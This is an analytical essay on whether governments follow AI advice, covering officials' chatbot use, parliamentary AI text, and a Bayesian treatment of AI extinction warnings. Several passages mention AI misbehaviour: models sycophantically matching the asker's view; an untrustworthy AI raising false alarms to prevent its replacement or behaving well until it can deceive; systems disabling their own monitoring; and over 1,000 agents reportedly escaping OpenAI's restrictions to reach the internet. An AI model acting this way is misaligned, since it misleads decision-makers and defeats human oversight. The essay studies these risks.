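Officials already consult chatbots, but outsiders have trouble finding out what they ask. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, describes an inquiry into Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses AI chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister, which is consistent with what he told the newspaper only if he used them solely for matters outside his job.

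*New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT. They included which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

AlgorithmWatch also tested how a model responds to the kind of request an official might write. In one test, a policy analyst asked for replies to two politicians' offices, each with a judgment on what the evidence showed about regulating AI. Both offices had asked for an evidence-based answer. The office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, had written in favour of strong regulation, and the model's reply was that the evidence supported it. When the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right leader, wrote about the burden on business, the reply was that the evidence supported caution. The model reported medium confidence both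 times.

The emails made different arguments and came from different parties, so the test can't show which difference changed the verdict. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes sometimes had no effect. But in this example, each office would have received a confident summary of the evidence that matched its existing view. Selective adherence normally requires a politician to ignore unwelcome advice, but these offices would not have received any.

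In another test, models rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university institute and 0.58 when attributed to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. The rating was lower because the foundation seemed unlikely to make such an argument. A person might instead rate the argument higher, since one that convinces a long-standing opponent may be unusually good. A minister who used an AI to screen advice could therefore miss that opponents had changed their minds.

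AlgorithmWatch also notes that the tariffs the Trump administration announced in April 2025 seemed to follow a formula that several chatbots gave for fixing trade deficits, though the chatbots had warned that it was very simplistic. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that nobody can prove the connection. If it is real, officials used the formula and disregarded the warning.

### Undisclosed AI in parliament

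Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied motions (proposals by members) in Sweden's parliament. They trained a detector on motions from before chatbots became common and on AI-written versions of them. In the 2025–26 session, the detector flagged at least one paragraph in 9.4 percent of motions, and it flagged 6.5 percent when it judged each motion as a whole. None of the flagged motions disclosed the use of AI.

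The detector mistakenly flagged a paragraph in 1 percent of motions from 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed, so the true share for 2025–26 may be nearer 8 percent. The whole-motion test made almost no such mistakes. In written statements to the British parliament, the share with a flagged paragraph rose from 2.4 percent in 2021 to 15.5 percent in early 2026.

*Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (Delaryd, 2026) reports no large differences between parties. Minerva Suvanto, who led the study, warns there that AI-written text is often so well phrased that the member who submits it may miss its errors. She also sees secrecy as a matter of trust. The study can't show how much AI influenced what members proposed, because one member may use a chatbot only to word a request already decided on, such as a new railway, while another may ask it what to propose.

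### "I asked Gemini"

*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes how South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an AI's answer during a political dispute in October 2026. The head of a new agency that investigates serious crimes had attended a cabinet meeting on 20 October. The opposition objected that the agency should keep its distance because it might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The next day Lee posted a reply from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the reply, keeping the agency's head out of cabinet meetings contradicted the law, which places the agency under the president's authority.

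Lee Ji-an (2026), a reporter for the newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, notes that the published answer also dismissed the opposition's case as sophistry. Critics asked why the president had relied on a private company's chatbot instead of an official legal opinion. Opposition politicians then consulted Gemini themselves. One asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agency's neutrality, and the answer was that attendance could create that perception. Another accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", and a third asked why the country didn't replace the president with Gemini.

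The published answers conflict less than the politicians suggested. A president may have the legal power to invite an investigator to cabinet meetings and still be unwise to use it. Lee asked mainly about the legal power and his opponents mainly about whether using it was wise, so each side could present the answer it got as settling the whole dispute.

Gemini probably had little or no influence on Lee's decision. Since January, he had wanted agency heads to attend, and his office said he was only checking legal facts. According to Park Ji-won (2026), also in *Segye Ilbo*, the office explained that Lee had already made the same argument at a cabinet meeting on 13 October. The AI's answer lent authority to a decision he had already made.

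Lee at least let his critics see what he was relying on. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, contrasts him with Donald Trump, who told reporters that he uses AI but would not say how. Lee was ridiculed for days for his openness, which gives other leaders a reason to keep their own use of AI private. Leaders who consult an AI in private can publish only the answers they like, which is a problem for Carl Shulman's hope that public AI advice would make leaders accountable for ignoring it.

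In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the AI ethicist Bryson (2026) thinks leaders should always say where their information comes from, so that others can check it. She warns that the sources a chatbot cites may not be the ones that produced its answer. For hard questions, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. A leader who did this and published all the answers would find it harder to pick a convenient one, but could still choose which question to ask.

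### Changing the adviser

A leader who dislikes an AI's answers may be able to change the AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its stated rationale is that Americans need reliable answers from AI and that ideological agendas distort them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes when it generated images. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers.

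Tests by Sean Westwood and colleagues suggest that the concern about bias had some basis, and a government can reasonably demand accuracy and neutrality. But agencies under the president decide whether a model is neutral, so a company that wants their contracts has a reason to avoid answers the president would dislike. If the company sells the same model to everyone, the public would get the more cautious answers too.

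A government has more direct control over a chatbot it runs itself. Trump launched one at America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal services. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that, on its first day, the chatbot contradicted his claims about the 2020 election by answering a question about widespread fraud with the statement that official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. Democratic politicians shared its answers with delight. A day later, it responded to the same question by declining to comment on past elections.

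On 1 October it was still unclear whether the administration had changed the chatbot's settings to stop it from contradicting the president. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, so any change did not cover every answer he might have found embarrassing. A single refusal might be random, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Someone could tell random variation from a new rule by asking the same question a hundred times each day, but would need the site's records to learn who made the rule and why.

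The example of the governor's barrier shows why control over the adviser matters. Suppose an official chatbot tells everyone that the governor should build the barrier. She would build it, because she would lose 4 points of support by ignoring the advice and only 3 by building. But suppose she could stop the chatbot from answering questions about floods, with a one in ten chance that voters would find out and punish her by 10 points. She would then lose 1 point on average from silencing it, plus the 0.8 points she risks from a flood, and the total of 1.8 is less than she would lose by building. Public advice therefore puts pressure on a leader only if the leader can't easily silence the adviser or someone is watching for changes to it.

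### When accepting advice pays

Following an AI's advice can also help a politician. Much of this advice, like the tax letters in Brazil, saves money and upsets hardly anyone. A mayor who uses an AI to time traffic lights better shortens queues and perhaps gets some credit.

An AI could shield politicians from some of the blame for harder decisions. If a respected system publicly recommended the barrier, voters might blame the governor less for the tax. If building lost her only half a point instead of 3, she would build even at a 2 percent risk, because she expects to lose 0.8 points by not building. The US Congress used an independent commission in a similar way to close military bases, which no member wants to lose from their own district. The commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members could complain loudly about a closure but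 couldn't stop it alone.

The commission gave members political cover partly because they couldn't rewrite its list. Lee's post gave him much less, since his opponents could get the answers they wanted from the same AI within minutes. A leader who wanted political cover from an AI would have to announce the system and the exact question before seeing the answer, and let an independent body run the query. Few leaders would agree to this if they already knew what they wanted to do.

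Voters might also demand that leaders heed an AI's advice. If Gilens and colleagues are right about prevention, a governor who advertised the barrier could gain support by building it. But if building it gains her a point, she would do so even if the AI correctly advised her that the risk was too small to justify the cost. Popular demand therefore makes her accept the advice only when it agrees with the voters.

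Some leaders will follow unpopular advice because they care about more than the next election. Maskin and Tirole expect the wish for a legacy to outweigh the wish for office when a decision is important enough. A governor who expected a flood to destroy her city might therefore build the barrier and accept losing 3 points.

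## Would an AI's advice on a threat to human survival be followed?

Even a leader willing to lose an election to prevent a catastrophe has to believe that one is coming. Suppose a highly capable AI correctly warns the world's governments that a profitable line of research, building AI systems that design their own successors, could kill everyone, and tells them to halt it. For the advice to work, governments must hear it, understand it, believe it, reach an agreement with their rivals and carry the agreement out. If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the advice will work only about 33 percent of the time. Making any one step certain would raise that to only about 41 percent.

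### A warning from people

American politicians faced a similar warning from human experts in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and posted publicly about the danger. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic after millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. A growing number of lawmakers called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), and Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". Some Republicans were alarmed too, including Representative Anna Paulina Luna, who asked for a special session on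 AI, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026).

Many people with the power to act did not believe the warning. President Trump said he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction, according to the same report. Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Trump then attacked the head of Anthropic and other executives who wanted regulation, according to Edelson's *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab and seemed to trust the technology but not the largest companies making it.

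Their suspicion has some basis. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors thought it could be worth $2 trillion. Talk of a product powerful enough to end the world might attract buyers, but it might also scare them away or lead to rules that cut profits. An AI that gave the same warning would probably meet the same suspicion, because one of these companies would have built it.

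An AI might explain the danger more clearly than human experts. Špecián (2024) points out in *Machine Advisors* that specialists often use technical terms and probabilities that politicians struggle to follow, and that few politicians have their own experts. A language model could answer every legislator's questions at the same time, in plain words. An official who took a 10 percent risk to mean "it probably won't happen" could ask the model, for comparison, how much risk regulators accept from a nuclear power station.

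### No track record and no second try

Nobody can check an AI's extinction warnings against outcomes the way a hospital can compare its diagnoses with what later happened to thousands of patients. Nobody would survive to learn from ignoring a correct warning, and people who heeded one might never find out whether the danger was real.

People can learn the outcome of an extinction warning only if they ignore it and survive, so every warning with a known outcome will look like a false alarm. Suppose an AI correctly warns of a 10 percent chance of extinction on five separate occasions, and people ignore it each time. Humanity has a 59 percent chance of surviving all five. If it does, the AI will seem to have raised five false alarms, although each warning was accurate.

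The burden of following such advice also falls differently than in medicine or personal finance. A patient who accepts an operation bears the pain and gets the benefit. A halt to AI research would hurt the leading companies and countries most, and they would have to agree to it, while everyone else would share the benefit.

### The trust problem

An AI that could get governments to accept good advice could also get them to accept bad advice. Halting research may look like the safe choice whether or not the warning is true, but an untrustworthy AI could have its own reasons for raising a false alarm, such as stopping people from building its replacement.

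Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a warning should change officials' minds. Suppose they initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the research is deadly and an 80 percent chance that their AI is trustworthy. A trustworthy AI would warn them 90 percent of the time if the research is deadly and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. An untrustworthy AI would warn them half the time either way.

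If the research is deadly, the chance of a warning is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. After a warning, the probability that the research is deadly is therefore:

(0.1 × 0.82) ÷ (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.14) ≈ 39 percent

The answer depends heavily on how far the officials trust the AI to begin with:

| Trust in the AI before the warning | Probability of danger after it | Trust in the AI after it |
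|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 21% |
| 80% | 39% | 52% |
| 99% | 65% | 96% |
| 100% | 67% | 100% |

A warning should also make officials trust the AI less, because an untrustworthy AI gives warnings far more often than a trustworthy one. Even officials who trusted the AI completely should be only 67 percent confident that a warning is correct, because in 1,000 situations like this one, a perfectly trustworthy AI would give 90 correct warnings and 45 false alarms.

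The calculation doesn't include persuasive skill. If both kinds of AI would be equally eloquent, eloquence doesn't help the officials tell which kind they are dealing with. A very eloquent AI might raise their estimate from 39 to 90 percent, but it could do the same with a false alarm. More trust would help if the officials had good reason for it. Years of good behaviour are only weak evidence, because an untrustworthy AI that hoped to deceive them later would also behave well until then.

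Whether a 39 percent risk is enough to halt the research depends on how much risk officials will tolerate. The AI's warning changes the decision only for officials who would continue at a 10 percent risk but stop at 39 percent. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026, Lord Strasburger argued that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry (Hansard, 2026), and by that standard the officials should have stopped before they asked the AI.

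### Ozone and climate

Governments have responded very differently to two scientific warnings about the whole planet. In 1974 researchers first described how certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Countries signed a treaty in Montreal in 1987 to control these chemicals. By 2007, 183 countries had ratified it and emissions had fallen by more than 95 percent, according to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). Research on global warming has a longer history, with an early paper dating from 1896, but this evidently didn't make the warning more effective. The United States rejected the climate treaty negotiated in Kyoto in 1997, and many countries that ratified it were not meeting their obligations.

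Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to what the United States expected to gain and lose. Its officials thought the benefits of protecting the ozone layer far exceeded the costs, so cutting emissions would benefit the country even if no other country did the same. American companies also led the development of substitutes. Influential studies of the Kyoto Protocol, however, suggested that the United States would lose even if every country complied, and American companies fought the rules.

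Britain did the opposite. It was slow to accept limits on ozone-destroying chemicals but supported limits on greenhouse gases (Orszag and Dinan 2008, *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*). General respect for scientists therefore can't explain either country's choices.

Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes the lesson Sunstein draws about cost-benefit analysis. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, instead distinguishes "tame" problems, which have a clear definition and solution, from "wicked" ones, which don't. This explanation overlaps with Sunstein's, because replacing a few chemicals is a clearer and cheaper task than replacing fossil fuels. The essay *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* also emphasises the 1985 discovery of the ozone hole, which was much larger than scientists had expected and created urgency after years of reluctance.

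A halt to AI research looks more like climate policy than ozone policy, because the research is profitable and has no obvious substitute. It would be harder than either in one respect, because partial action may achieve little. In the mid-1970s the United States accounted for almost half of the world's use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, so it could prevent a lot of damage by itself. But if a single laboratory can complete the deadly research, closing half the laboratories may only delay the disaster. A country that stopped alone would give up the profits from its research and might gain very little.

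Lord Markham made a similar argument in the Lords. He feared that a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda continued, and he thought superintelligent AI would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Lord Tarassenko also thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal treaty as proof that countries can agree quickly when a threat is universal, even during the Cold War. Lord Hunt, who had called the debate, reported that Demis Hassabis would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. The government did not commit to seeking one.

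Such an agreement could be much easier to reach if all the rivals were convinced that finishing the research would kill them. Rivals who doubt the danger each want to finish first, but if none wanted to finish, each would have a reason to accept inspections in return for inspecting the others. Climate negotiators never had this advantage, because some countries expected to lose little from a warmer world. Even with an agreement, a government that came to think it could do the research safely might cheat.

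### Politicians who quote chatbots

Politicians have already consulted chatbots about AI policy, with little visible effect. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Marsha Blackburn said she had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate AI. ChatGPT had given her four arguments for regulation, four against and a reminder that the decision was up to Congress, according to PC Gamer's *Lawmaker asks ChatGPT if the government should regulate AI*. She then moved on to the subject of copyright.

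Senator Bernie Sanders got a more definite answer from Anthropic's Claude in a video he published on 19 March 2026, according to IBTimes UK. He asked whether the country should stop building data centres for AI. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) recounts that Claude first suggested strict rules on personal data instead. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block such rules. Claude began its reply with "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive", and went on to support the halt.

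Techdirt treats this as plain sycophancy. Its writer told Claude in advance that he wanted to show how silly the video was, and got answers that criticised Sanders. But Sanders had given a relevant reason, and a good adviser may change a recommendation on learning that the better option is unavailable. Claude's second answer is weak mainly because companies able to block data rules could presumably block a halt to construction too.

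Six days after the video, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose the halt. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) presents it as a pause to protect humanity. Sanders had already demanded a moratorium in December 2025, so Claude's answer did not give him the idea (Marx, 2026, *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*). Despite Claude's support, most lawmakers in both parties opposed the moratorium, and the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with a warning that it would be a "surrender flag" to China (Fortune, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data center construction*).

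Sanders (2026) used AI as evidence in a different way in September, when his *Pause AI Development NOW* quoted messages that AI agents sent one another after more than 1,000 of them had got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached the internet. This incident is better evidence than a chatbot's opinion, because investigators can examine what the agents did without believing anything they wrote. Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence on the same day as his piece, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). No AI itself raised the alarm about extinction in any of these cases.

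### Advisers that rivals share

Goldhaber hopes AI advisers could help with both belief and agreement. In his proposal, the advisers use reliable methods for finding the truth, and they share enough of these methods for people to trust the reasoning of one another's advisers. Everyone would know what the others had heard, and know that the others knew it too, which game theorists call common knowledge.

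Common knowledge can change a decision even when nobody's view changes. Suppose all 100 members of a senate would vote for a halt if they expected at least 50 colleagues to join them, but each thinks only 20 would. The halt fails even though everyone wants it. If all their AI advisers publicly give the same warning, and every senator knows the others trust it, each can expect a majority and the halt passes. Goldhaber imagines a similar shift among the public. He insists that nobody should build the advisers to favour a halt, since that would destroy the trust they depend on.

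He also lists weaknesses in the idea. Companies have an incentive to make their advisers play down the dangers of AI, and trustworthy advisers may take longer to build than dangerous systems. Another difficulty is that rivals can agree more easily when their advisers are similar, but agreement between similar advisers is weaker evidence. Suppose officials consult two AIs, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being trustworthy, and both warn them. The probability of danger in the earlier example rises from 39 to 79 percent. If the second AI is a copy of the first and always gives the same answer, the probability stays at 39 percent.

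### Advisers for parliaments

Špecián proposes giving AI advisers to the members of a democratic assembly. The members would question the AI individually, then debate and vote without it. He expects debate to expose invented facts and hidden value judgments, and voting to cancel out many of the remaining mistakes. If 301 members each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

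But if all 301 follow the same AI, and it has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority also has a 60 percent chance. Špecián therefore suggests using several models with different training and having them criticise one another's advice. This would help only if the models made different mistakes, and leading models often agreed on the Swiss questionnaire. An assembly also decides only for its own country, so even a perfect vote would not solve the problem of rivals.

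### Forecasts and proofs

An AI could earn trust by publishing forecasts that anyone can later compare with events. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes judging AI systems partly by how well they signal uncertainty, which a long record can test. If an AI does this well, about one in ten of the events it gives a 10 percent chance should happen. The objection is that a good record on elections and harvests reveals little about how well the AI can forecast extinction, and even less about whether it would be honest when it could gain by lying.

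Forecasts that follow from the warning itself would be more useful. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes falsifiability, along with competence and good conduct, a condition for trusting an AI as a source of knowledge. Suppose the AI predicts that within six months the new systems will try to disable their own monitoring, and experts judge that this has an 80 percent chance of happening if the research is deadly and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If it happens, the probability that the research is deadly rises from 39 to 72 percent. The experts have to estimate those chances themselves, because an untrustworthy AI could pick a prediction that would come true either way.

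The surest way around the trust problem is to give reasons that people can check without trusting the AI. In mathematics, an AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a separate program can check every step. A proof that passes is equally good whether or not the AI is honest. The ozone hole was similar evidence, because governments that distrusted one another could each measure it.

A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Whether a new AI system would behave as the assumptions state has to be tested, and nobody would survive a full test that went badly. Tests on weaker systems could settle part of the question. Publishing evidence of some dangers, such as an engineered virus, could also teach someone how to cause the disaster. Rival governments could let their own scientists examine such evidence in secret, but everyone else would have to take the scientists'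 word for it.
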